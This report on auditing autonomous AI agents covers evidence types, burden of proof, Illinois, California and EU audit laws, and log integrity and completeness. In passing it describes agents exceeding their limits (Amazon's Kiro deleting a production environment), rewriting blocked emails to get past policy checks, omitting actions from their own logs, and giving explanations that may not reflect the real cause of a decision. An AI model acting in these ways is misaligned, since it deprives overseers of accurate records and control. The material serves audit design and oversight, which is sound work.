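# Auditing autonomous AI systems: enforceable requirements, the weight of explanations and the burden of proof

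## What an audit of an autonomous system has to decide

In an audit, someone examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and gives a reasoned conclusion. AI systems now need auditors because some of them pay insurance claims, send emails and change live computer systems without a person approving each step. The auditor has to decide whether such a system complies with the rules that bind it. Much of the evidence comes from the system itself or from the auditee, the developer or operator whose system or conduct the auditor examines.

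### Audits, evaluations, certificates and investigations

An evaluation can simply measure something about an AI system, such as how often it completes a coding task, but an audit also needs a criterion for judging the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI companies, divides an audit into evaluation and verification. In verification, the auditor checks whether a specific claim by the company is true. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the examination of the technology and prefers "assurance" for the wider work, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The wider sense of "audit" is more useful to a regulator, since a violation can lie in an operator's procedures as easily as in its model.

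Much of what researchers have published as AI audits would not count as an audit in an older industry. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research on AI audits, sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic use of a standard or certification, and an assessment of the whole system's risks. Over 66% of the audits in the studies it covers are concepts or proposals, and fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard. The criteria therefore differ from study to study, and a system that passes one audit may fail another.

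An audit can lead to certification, in which an authorized body declares that a system meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues note that a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

An incident investigation starts from a known harm and works backwards. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) recounts how, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and set off a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. An investigator would ask how that deletion came about, while an auditor would ask whether all of the agent's actions over some period met the rules, including those nobody complained about. Both need to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy,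 and who or what was responsible, which are the questions at the centre of the framework in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

### What goes missing when nobody approves each action

An autonomous system is an AI system that acts in the world without a person approving each action. Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines to the car industry's levels of automated driving.

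For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, which they name after the part left to the user:

- **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent comes to the user only for a green light in specified risky situations.
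- **Observer:** the user can only monitor.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and that its capability does not dictate it. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple one can have a lot if it runs calculations in the background unsupervised. An auditor can therefore treat a missing approval step as a decision someone made and ask for the reasons behind it.

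A clerk who approves a payment can later tell an auditor what was on the screen and why the payment looked right, and a second clerk can contradict that account. Without the approval step, no one witnesses the action, and the auditor has only the traces it leaves.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that an agent's own log may be the only record of its actions, and that the agent under control often records its own approvals. Auditors can use cryptographic signatures to detect altered entries, but not events the agent never logged. Nian and colleagues add that agent logs seldom represent retries and approvals as separate steps. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether it was an ordinary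 message or a way to get around the check.

An agent's mistakes can also spread more widely than a person's. A clerk who misreads a policy clause mishandles only their own cases, while an agent can repeat the misreading wherever the clause comes up. Gardhouse and Oueslati stress that agents may act too fast for anyone to intervene, and that some of their actions, such as placing orders or executing transactions, may be irreversible.

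Poor records are avoidable. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a design in which software checks each action before it runs and writes a record that reveals tampering. An operator with sparse logs can hardly argue that better ones would have slowed the agent down.

### An insurer's agent and its two rules

A constructed example makes the problem concrete. An insurer runs an AI agent that settles 40,000 claims a quarter alone, under two rules.

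- **Rule A:** the agent makes no payment above €2,000 without a person's prior approval. There are 5,000 such payments in the quarter.
- **Rule B:** the agent refuses no claim because of the claimant's disability. The tolerated violation rate is 1 in 1,000 refusals.

Rule A has no tolerance, so one unapproved payment among the 5,000 breaks it. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, Rule A makes people approvers of the large payments and observers of the rest. Their scheme allows the approving "user" to be another AI agent, but Rule A requires a person.

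Real insurers are close to this. The American insurer Lemonade says in its annual report, the *2025 Form 10-K*, that its claims bot takes the first report of a loss 96% of the time and that the company had automated roughly 55% of its claims by the end of 2025. Human specialists handle the claims that the bot has no authority to settle. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Allianz Partners used AI agents to cut processing from days to minutes but left the decisions to humans. The same article describes a pilot in which regulators in 12 US states are testing a tool for assessing how insurers use AI.

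### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor of the insurer's agent can draw on four kinds of evidence.

- **Records** are traces of what happened, such as logs, approvals and bank transfers. The best are independent records, written by something that the auditee's agent and its team do not control.
- **Tests** show how the system responds to cases that the auditor chooses.
- **Formal proof** is a mathematical demonstration that a program cannot do a certain thing, given stated assumptions about the program and its surroundings.
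- **Post-hoc explanations** are accounts of why the system acted as it did, produced after the decision by a separate method or by the system itself.

Many language models write out text while they work towards an answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Because this text precedes the answer, a stored copy is a record and can prove that the model wrote those words. But the words may not name what caused the decision, and an explanation written afterwards raises the same doubt.

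### An event and a reason

Rule A concerns an event, a person's approval of each of the 5,000 payments before it was made. An approval can leave a record of a name, a claim number, an amount and a time earlier than the bank transfer. Nian and colleagues call rules of this type structural policies, meaning that a machine can check them against the record if the record has the necessary fields. Even a record with those fields will not show what the approver understood, as Zhao and colleagues note of a similar rule about emails. Rule A as written does not depend on that, although staff approving payments without reading them would be a separate problem for the insurer.

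Rule B concerns the reason for a decision. Suppose a claimant with a disability files twelve days late, and the agent refuses the claim and records "late filing" as the ground. The file contains the medical report and the filing date, both accurate. The agent may refuse everyone who files twelve days late, or it may overlook short delays for most people but enforce the deadline against claimants with a disability. An auditor cannot tell which from this file alone, however carefully the insurer kept it.

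An auditor can then ask the agent why it refused. It will answer, probably fluently, that the claim arrived after the deadline. The claim did arrive late, but that may not be why the agent refused it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what in fact caused the output. Faithfulness can't be judged by how plausible the explanation sounds, because the late filing would sound just as convincing whether or not it caused the refusal.

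Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that in common-law systems the prosecution must prove both the prohibited act and the accompanying state of mind, such as intent. Someone can cause a death without intending to, so proving the act does not prove the state of mind. The parallel with Rules A and B is close but imperfect, because Rule B is about what the refusal rested on. A disability could lead to a refusal through a correlated detail, such as a type of medical invoice, without anything that could properly be called intent. An auditor can therefore leave aside whether the agent has a mind, but must still answer the difficult question of what caused the refusal.

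### Who loses when the evidence runs out

An auditor can find a claim about an agent supported, contradicted or undecidable, where undecidable means that the evidence needed is missing. A court cannot leave a claim undecided, as Lord Hoffmann said in the 2008 House of Lords case *In re B (Children)*: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the judges remain in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses. A regulator that receives an undecidable audit is closer to the judge's position, since it must either act against the insurer or leave the agent running.

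If a washing machine fails eight months after delivery, the buyer may believe it was defective from the start while the seller suspects overloading, and neither may be able to show what state it was in when it arrived. The burden of proof then determines which of them loses. Ordinarily it would be the buyer, who is making the claim. But EU law contains a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as established until the other side disproves it. Under the directive on sales of goods, whose text Better Regulation's *Article 11 Burden of proof* (2019) reproduces, a defect that appears within a year of delivery is presumed to have been there at delivery. The seller has to prove otherwise, or show that the presumption does not suit the goods or the defect. The version in the Irish Statute Book also runs for 12 months. If the machine had failed in Ireland in the fourteenth month, the presumption would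 no longer apply and the buyer would probably lose on the same evidence.

A third matter is the standard of proof, which is how probable a fact must be before it counts as established. Most civil cases use the balance of probabilities, which means the fact must be more likely than not. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court quotes a judge who in 1974 restated this as odds of at least 51 to 49. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

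Ross describes one way to justify the difference: comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and *p* is the probability of guilt, then convicting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *p*. Conviction is therefore better only when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold drops to one half, which is the civil standard. A regulator could reason the same way about the insurer, weighing the harm of leaving a discriminating agent in service against the harm of stopping a lawful one.

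The best-known example of the great damage a badly placed presumption can do is the Post Office's prosecution of people who ran its branches over shortfalls that appeared in its accounting software, Horizon, which turned out to have serious faults. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) ranks the affair as the country's worst mass miscarriage of justice in modern times. *The harm that judges do* (2020) describes a presumption in English law that a computer was operating reliably, so that anyone who objected to a document from it had to produce some evidence to the contrary. The people who ran the branches therefore needed evidence about a system they could not look inside, while the Post Office, which relied on its output, faced no equal demand at the outset.

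### Three questions for the auditor

Before opening any files, the insurer's auditor faces a related choice about how far to trust the auditee and its system. In an adversarial audit, the auditor assumes that either may conceal information or mislead. Such an audit costs more and needs deeper access, so the auditor has to decide when the suspicion justifies both. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception.

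An audit must also decide whether an explanation can ever replace proof, or the records and tests that an auditor would otherwise demand. For Rule A, an auditor is unlikely to be tempted to accept an explanation instead, because a payment either has an approval or lacks one. For Rule B, the agent's own account may be the easiest evidence to get, and the insurer will have plenty of it.

Someone also has to bear the burden of proof. The law could require the insurer to show that its agent complies, perhaps through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Or the law could require the claimant to show that the disability changed the outcome. The claimant who filed twelve days late has only one refusal letter, while the insurer has the agent, its logs and the other claims from that quarter.

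## Which laws require an audit and what the auditor must examine

The insurer's auditor can read the agent's logs only if the insurer agrees or a law requires the insurer to provide them. An insurer that volunteers for an audit can choose what to show the auditor, and few AI laws remove that choice completely. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California regulates auditors but leaves audits voluntary, and the EU asks most makers of high-risk systems to assess themselves.

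### What an enforceable requirement needs

If a statute only required companies to have their AI agents audited, an insurer could comply by hiring a friendly consultant, showing them a few slides and filing the report unread. An audit requirement needs six parts to prevent this.

- **A duty:** a named party must commission or undergo the audit by a certain date.
- **A criterion:** the auditor compares the system or the conduct with a stated rule.
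- **A right of access:** the auditor can obtain the necessary records and systems even if the auditee would rather withhold them.
- **A qualified auditor:** the law sets conditions of competence and independence.
- **A report that someone must read:** the findings reach a person with the power to act on them.
- **A sanction:** the auditee loses something if it refuses the audit or breaks the rule.

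The criterion determines what passing the audit shows. If the insurer only had to follow its own claims manual, and the manual did not mention disability, the agent could break Rule B every day and still pass.

### Illinois: a yearly audit against the developer's own framework

The firmest audit duty in American AI safety law is in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act does not cover an insurer that rents such a model to settle claims, because the insurer did not train it.

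Illinois's audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing, that California and New York impose similar transparency and reporting duties on developers but require no audit.

The auditor examines whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The framework must cover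 ten topics, including the developer's own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous and the risks of using models inside the company.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the true score and added safeguards if the score required them. If a model that scores 70 is already dangerous, the developer can release it without safeguards and the auditor will still find that it complied. The audit therefore tests whether the developer met the Act's duties and followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

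Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If a developer told the public that its model posed little risk while its own test results indicated otherwise, an auditor would have good reason to compare the two. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new model, so it can't avoid the comparison by staying silent.

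The enacted text limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. An auditor could therefore in principle confirm full compliance with Section 10 at a company that had failed to report an incident. Oddly, the Act lets developers comply with a federal regime instead only if that regime includes independent audits of incident reporting.

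#### Access, the report and what the state sees

The Illinois Act requires the developer to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify who decides what is necessary in a dispute, and it does not mention testing the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model itself, but a developer could plausibly answer that the word means documents.

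The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Few published AI audits refer to any standards, so it is unclear which ones the legislators had in mind. The Act bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer but does not create a licence for auditors.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, disclose any conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. Substantial compliance is a looser standard than Rule A, which allows no deviations. An Illinois auditor could record a single lapse as a deviation, or judge it immaterial and leave it out.

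Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. If the officials ask for access to the report, the Act again grants it "with redactions". Legislators evidently expected officials to hold some unredacted versions, because another provision exempts these from freedom of information requests, but the audit provisions do not require the developer to supply one. Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main civil penalties, and may have to decide whether to do so without having read the full findings.

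### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2025 he signed a compromise, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not require an outsider to check whether the published documents are true. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance, according to a digest by the California Legislature.

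On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who do the checking. Mondaq carries a law firm's summary of both.

Under AB 1405, nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Applicants must list their certifications, describe their services and supply a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. Clients can therefore see who the auditor is and how it works, but applicants apparently don't have to pass a test of skill. Registered auditors must meet independence rules and keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and say whether the auditee followed its own internal safety standards.

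SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditor. An auditor can apply to the same agency to be designated an independent verification organization (IVO) by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics for doing so. A committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, published by the California Assembly, calls IVOs "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. An IVO could therefore assess whether a developer's thresholds are adequate, which the Illinois auditor need not do. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The main incentive to do so is legal, since a company sued over a harm can cite its audit, which the court may treat as relevant but not conclusive.

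#### The executive order and its deadlines

Nine days later Newsom signed an order to speed both laws up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets three deadlines:

- **November 16, 2026:** the Government Operations Agency recommends changes to the state's AI safety laws.
- **May 1, 2027:** the agency publishes the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs.
- **December 1, 2027:** the agency completes its duties under Section 11549.82(a) of the Government Code and begins the actions in subsection (b).

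Summaries give different dates for the opening of the register of auditors because the order cites the code section without naming the register. The account on Mondaq gives May 1, 2027 in one passage and December 1, 2027 in another. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the December date, which is the better reading because the order's May deadline concerns only the criteria for IVOs and the code section behind them. The ban on unregistered auditing begins in 2029 in either case.

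#### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it two days later. According to Random Length News, it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

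These proposals would fix the main weaknesses of the Illinois audit. The auditor would apply the state's standards instead of the developer's, test the model as well as read about it, and report in full to officials who could act. The state could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect before court review, but the developer could ask for an injunction. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and possibly having state officials assign auditors to companies.

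None of this is law yet. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on December 2 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another order to prepare state agencies for them. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations. The new legislature meets on December 7. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants independent verification written into law, will probably decide whether to call a special session.

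Federal law does not add an audit requirement to the states' laws. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the steps are voluntary and that the document signalled no government regulation for now. A company that broke the pledge might lose some goodwill, but it would not violate an audit rule.

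### The EU: most providers assess themselves

The EU AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts or toys. The provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, which include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

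Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, in eight areas that include recruitment, education, credit and policing. For seven of the eight, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Then it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If all three requirements are met, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

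This kind of assessment has a criterion and a written conclusion, but no independent person has to review either before the sale. A regulator may later ask for the documents and find that the provider was wrong. Until then, the declaration records what the provider concluded about its own work.

The Act requires an outside assessor, which it calls a notified body, in two situations:

- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition, need one if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards or if no such standards exist. A provider that has applied them in full may choose to assess itself.
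- **Products under other safety laws**, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in those laws. If that procedure calls for a notified body, the body also checks the AI requirements.

A notified body working under the AI Act's own procedure has stronger access than an Illinois auditor. It can examine the training and test data, demand further tests, and run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also access the trained model, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means and found them insufficient.

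These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents, come under separate rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when a provider's documents are insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. This is the strongest right of access in any of these laws, but the Office decides when to use it, so a provider may go years without an evaluation.

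#### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act's measures are poorly suited to agents. Their point about speed applies most directly to the human oversight rule, which requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that a person can override its output or stop it. If an agent completes an irreversible transaction in under a second, a stop button will not prevent the harm. A provider could document the button, pass its own assessment and sell an agent that nobody can effectively oversee.

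The Act requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's autonomy and risks, so a button that nobody can press in time arguably fails the requirement. A provider could instead require human approval before the action, as Rule A does for payments above €2,000. This works when someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance, but less well when an agent causes harm through many small steps, none of which would have required approval.

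A second difficulty is that the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, while a general agent can do work that its provider never listed. Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and must assess it. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The company may then lack the documents it needs to assess the agent, in which case a notified body or regulator that examines the company will lack them too. The critics seem to be right on this point.

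### How the laws compare

The table sets each law against the six parts of an enforceable requirement.

| Law | Duty to audit | Criterion | Access | Auditor | Who gets the findings | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Independent and competent; no licence | Public and state, with redactions | Civil penalty |
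| California SB 53 | None | Disclosure duties | None for auditors | None | Public and state get the company's own disclosures | Civil penalty |
| California AB 1405 | None | State law that applies to the auditee | By agreement | Registered, from 2029 | The client | Auditor's removal from the register |
| California SB 813 | None | Risk metrics that the IVO identifies | By agreement | Designated IVO | The client | Auditor's loss of designation |
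| EU AI Act, most Annex III systems | Self-assessment before sale, from December 2027 | High-risk requirements | Provider holds everything | The provider | Regulators, on request | Fines |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Outside assessment before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk requirements | Documents, data and, as a last resort, the model | Notified body | Provider; regulators on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale; fines |
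| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None; the AI Office may evaluate | Duties on model providers | Programming interface or source code | AI Office or its experts | AI Office | Fines |

Only the Illinois law and the EU's notified-body procedure contain all six parts in some form, and the Illinois law's provisions on access and on what officials can read are weak. Narrower laws also require audits, such as New York City's rules on automated hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act for the largest online platforms.

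None of these laws clearly covers the insurer's agent. Illinois law would not apply even if the insurer did business there, because the insurer did not train the model. In the EU, the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An agent that settles claims does neither, so it is probably not high-risk under that entry. The AI Office could evaluate the underlying model, but it would learn little about the insurer's instructions to the agent or the software that releases payments.

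Rules A and B still bind the insurer. Rule A may come from the insurer's own risk controls or from a condition imposed by a supervisor, and Rule B may come from national equality law. EU insurance law already lets supervisors demand information from an insurer and inspect its premises, so a regulator would have a right of access to examine the agent. It might also be able to impose sanctions, but no AI statute would specify which records to request or how many bad refusals amount to a violation.

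## Stating the claim and collecting the records that settle it

With no AI statute specifying the records, the insurer and its auditor have to agree on them, and should do so before anyone opens a log. If the auditor starts with the logs and finds nine large payments without an approval, the insurer could reply that a manager approved them by phone, or that Rule A never covered payments to repair shops. Either reply would be harder to make if both sides had already written down what counts as an approval and which payments the rule covers.

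### From a duty to an auditable claim

Companies rarely describe their agents in terms that anyone could check. Zhao and colleagues take the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them, and which states that "a person approves every external email". They call a claim auditable when it specifies four elements before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
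- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the decision rule, which links possible findings to verdicts

An auditor could read every log the company owns and still be unable to settle the claim "Our agent is safe", because it does not specify a policy, a period or a record whose contents could show it to be false.

The firm's statement about emails is more specific but still lacks all four elements. Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a permission, called a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

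The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. The firm could therefore pass the audit even if its agent sent hundreds of those emails without approval. Anyone who relies on the verdict needs to read the new claim rather than the original.

Similarly, the international standard for assurance work requires accountants to ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

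The insurer's claim under Rule A could look like this:

| Element | Rule A, third quarter |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version in force on July 1: before the agent pays more than €2,000, a signed-in employee approves the payment in the approval system, which records the claim number, payee and amount |
| Actions and period | All payments above €2,000 that the agent makes from July 1 to September 30; instalments on one claim count as a single payment |
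| Records and writers | Payment list (the bank); approval log (the approval system, which the finance department runs); agent's log (the agent) |
| Decision rule | One payment with no approval in a complete approval log contradicts the claim; support requires a matching approval for every payment on the bank's list; anything else is undecidable |

Without the line on instalments, the agent could settle a €3,600 claim in two payments of €1,800 and never need approval.

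Rule B is harder to state in this form, because no existing log would settle it. The auditor will have to produce the evidence by testing the agent.

The decision rule in the table follows Zhao and colleagues' general rule for claims that every action complied. A single genuine violation contradicts such a claim. If the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, which must show that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable and the auditor names the missing record.

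### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues follow the March claim through five situations they invented for teaching. The firm has three sets of records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm.

In the first situation, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, because the configuration shows what the agent could do in March but not what it did.

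In the second, the auditor has all three records for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and a matching hash. The agent's log lists the same approval. This email complied, but the claim covers all of March, so the auditor still has to match each of the month's other deliveries to an approval.

In the third situation, the agent sent an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that a user gave in the chat window, and the gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete and contains no grant for the email, so the email violated P-7 and the claim is contradicted. The confirmation doesn't satisfy P-7, even if the user clicked the button and meant it, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation and P-7 requires a grant from the server.

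In the fourth case, the agent's log lists no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor reports the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, because someone may have approved a grant that the surviving records don't show. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, nobody can decide from those records whether the rule was followed, however many other events they contain.

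In the fifth, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email also stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

### Three conditions for support

Auditors already check for missing entries and false approvals in ordinary companies, but both are harder to rule out when an agent keeps its own log. Zhao and colleagues set three conditions for the evidence and prove that it cannot support the claim unless it meets all three.

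All three proofs use the same argument. Two versions of the quarter could leave the auditor with identical records, even though every payment had an approval in the first and one payment lacked it in the second. An auditor who works only from the records must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable."

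#### An independent record of every action

An agent's log can show an approval for every payment it lists and still omit a payment that nobody approved. An auditor who reads only the log therefore can't establish that every payment was approved. The bank's list would reveal the omission, because it includes payments the agent didn't log.

The auditor should compare the bank's list of payments with the agent's log in both directions. Checking each payment on the bank's list against the log finds payments the agent left out, and checking each log entry against the bank's list finds entries for payments that never happened. The bank's list must also cover every route the money could take, so if the agent could pay from a second account, the auditor needs that account's statements too.

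Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a simple measure of coverage:

*C* = *M* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of events the auditor expects to find and *M* is the number of those the records confirm. *N* must come from a source other than the records being examined. Suppose the bank made 5,000 payments and the agent logged 4,990 of them. If the auditor takes *N* from the agent's log, coverage is 4,990 out of 4,990, or 100%. With the bank's figure, coverage is 99.8% and ten payments need explaining.

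#### An approval of the exact action

Suppose the approval log shows that an employee approved "payment on claim 7731" but omits the amount, and the bank's records show a payment of €24,000. The employee may have approved €24,000, or she may have approved €2,400 and the agent added a zero. The records would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show that a person approved this payment. They also cannot show this if only the agent recorded the approval, since it could have written the entry when nobody had approved anything.

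Zhao and colleagues would let a person approve payments in a batch, provided that the approval lists each action in it. They argue that requiring a person to approve every payment one at a time may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. A batch approval that lists each action is just as easy to check as separate approvals.

#### Completeness as well as integrity

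A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and it is complete if nothing is missing. Vendors often offer cryptographically protected logs as audit trails, but the protection mostly concerns integrity rather than completeness.

A tamper-evident log usually begins with a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes entry 2, its hash and the hashes of all later entries change, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. A digital signature lets the auditor check that the holder of a particular secret key signed those exact entries.

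An insurer that holds both the log and the key can still cheat by changing entry 2, recomputing all the later hashes and signing the result again. To stop this, someone outside the insurer has to keep a checkpoint, a dated copy of the latest hash. The rewritten chain will not match it.

These checks don't reveal a payment that never entered the log. If the agent makes four payments and logs three, the chain of three entries is unbroken, every signature is valid, and the checkpoint matches. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

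Brömme lists similar limits for other kinds of protection. A signature can show which key signed a record but not that the signer was honest. Depositing a hash with an outside service can show that the record existed by a certain time but not when the event happened.

These protections are still worth having, because without them an insurer could delete an embarrassing entry before an audit. Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches to agent logging and auditing and found that only two included some form of tamper-evident record.

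The proofs rest on assumptions that an auditor should check. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent may leave actions out of its log but never records one it did not take, and that independent writers are always accurate. The first assumption does not always hold, since software can log a payment that later fails. Where this can happen, the auditor needs the bank's record of the payment as well as the agent's log entry to prove a violation. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real logs.

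### How much tampering a record can withstand

The firm in the email example runs its own mail gateway. The agent's team cannot alter the gateway's log, but the firm's management presumably could order someone to do so. To address this problem, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence according to who could falsify it without detection, and also grades the auditor's independence.

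| Grade | Typical record | Tampering that could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | Any |
| 1 | An ordinary log that the operator or provider controls | Changes by the operator, the provider or the company hosting the system |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose hashes an outside witness holds | False entries that the provider creates before they reach the log |
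| 3 | Signed and witnessed records from attested execution, in which secure hardware vouches for the code that ran | A compromise of the secure hardware itself |

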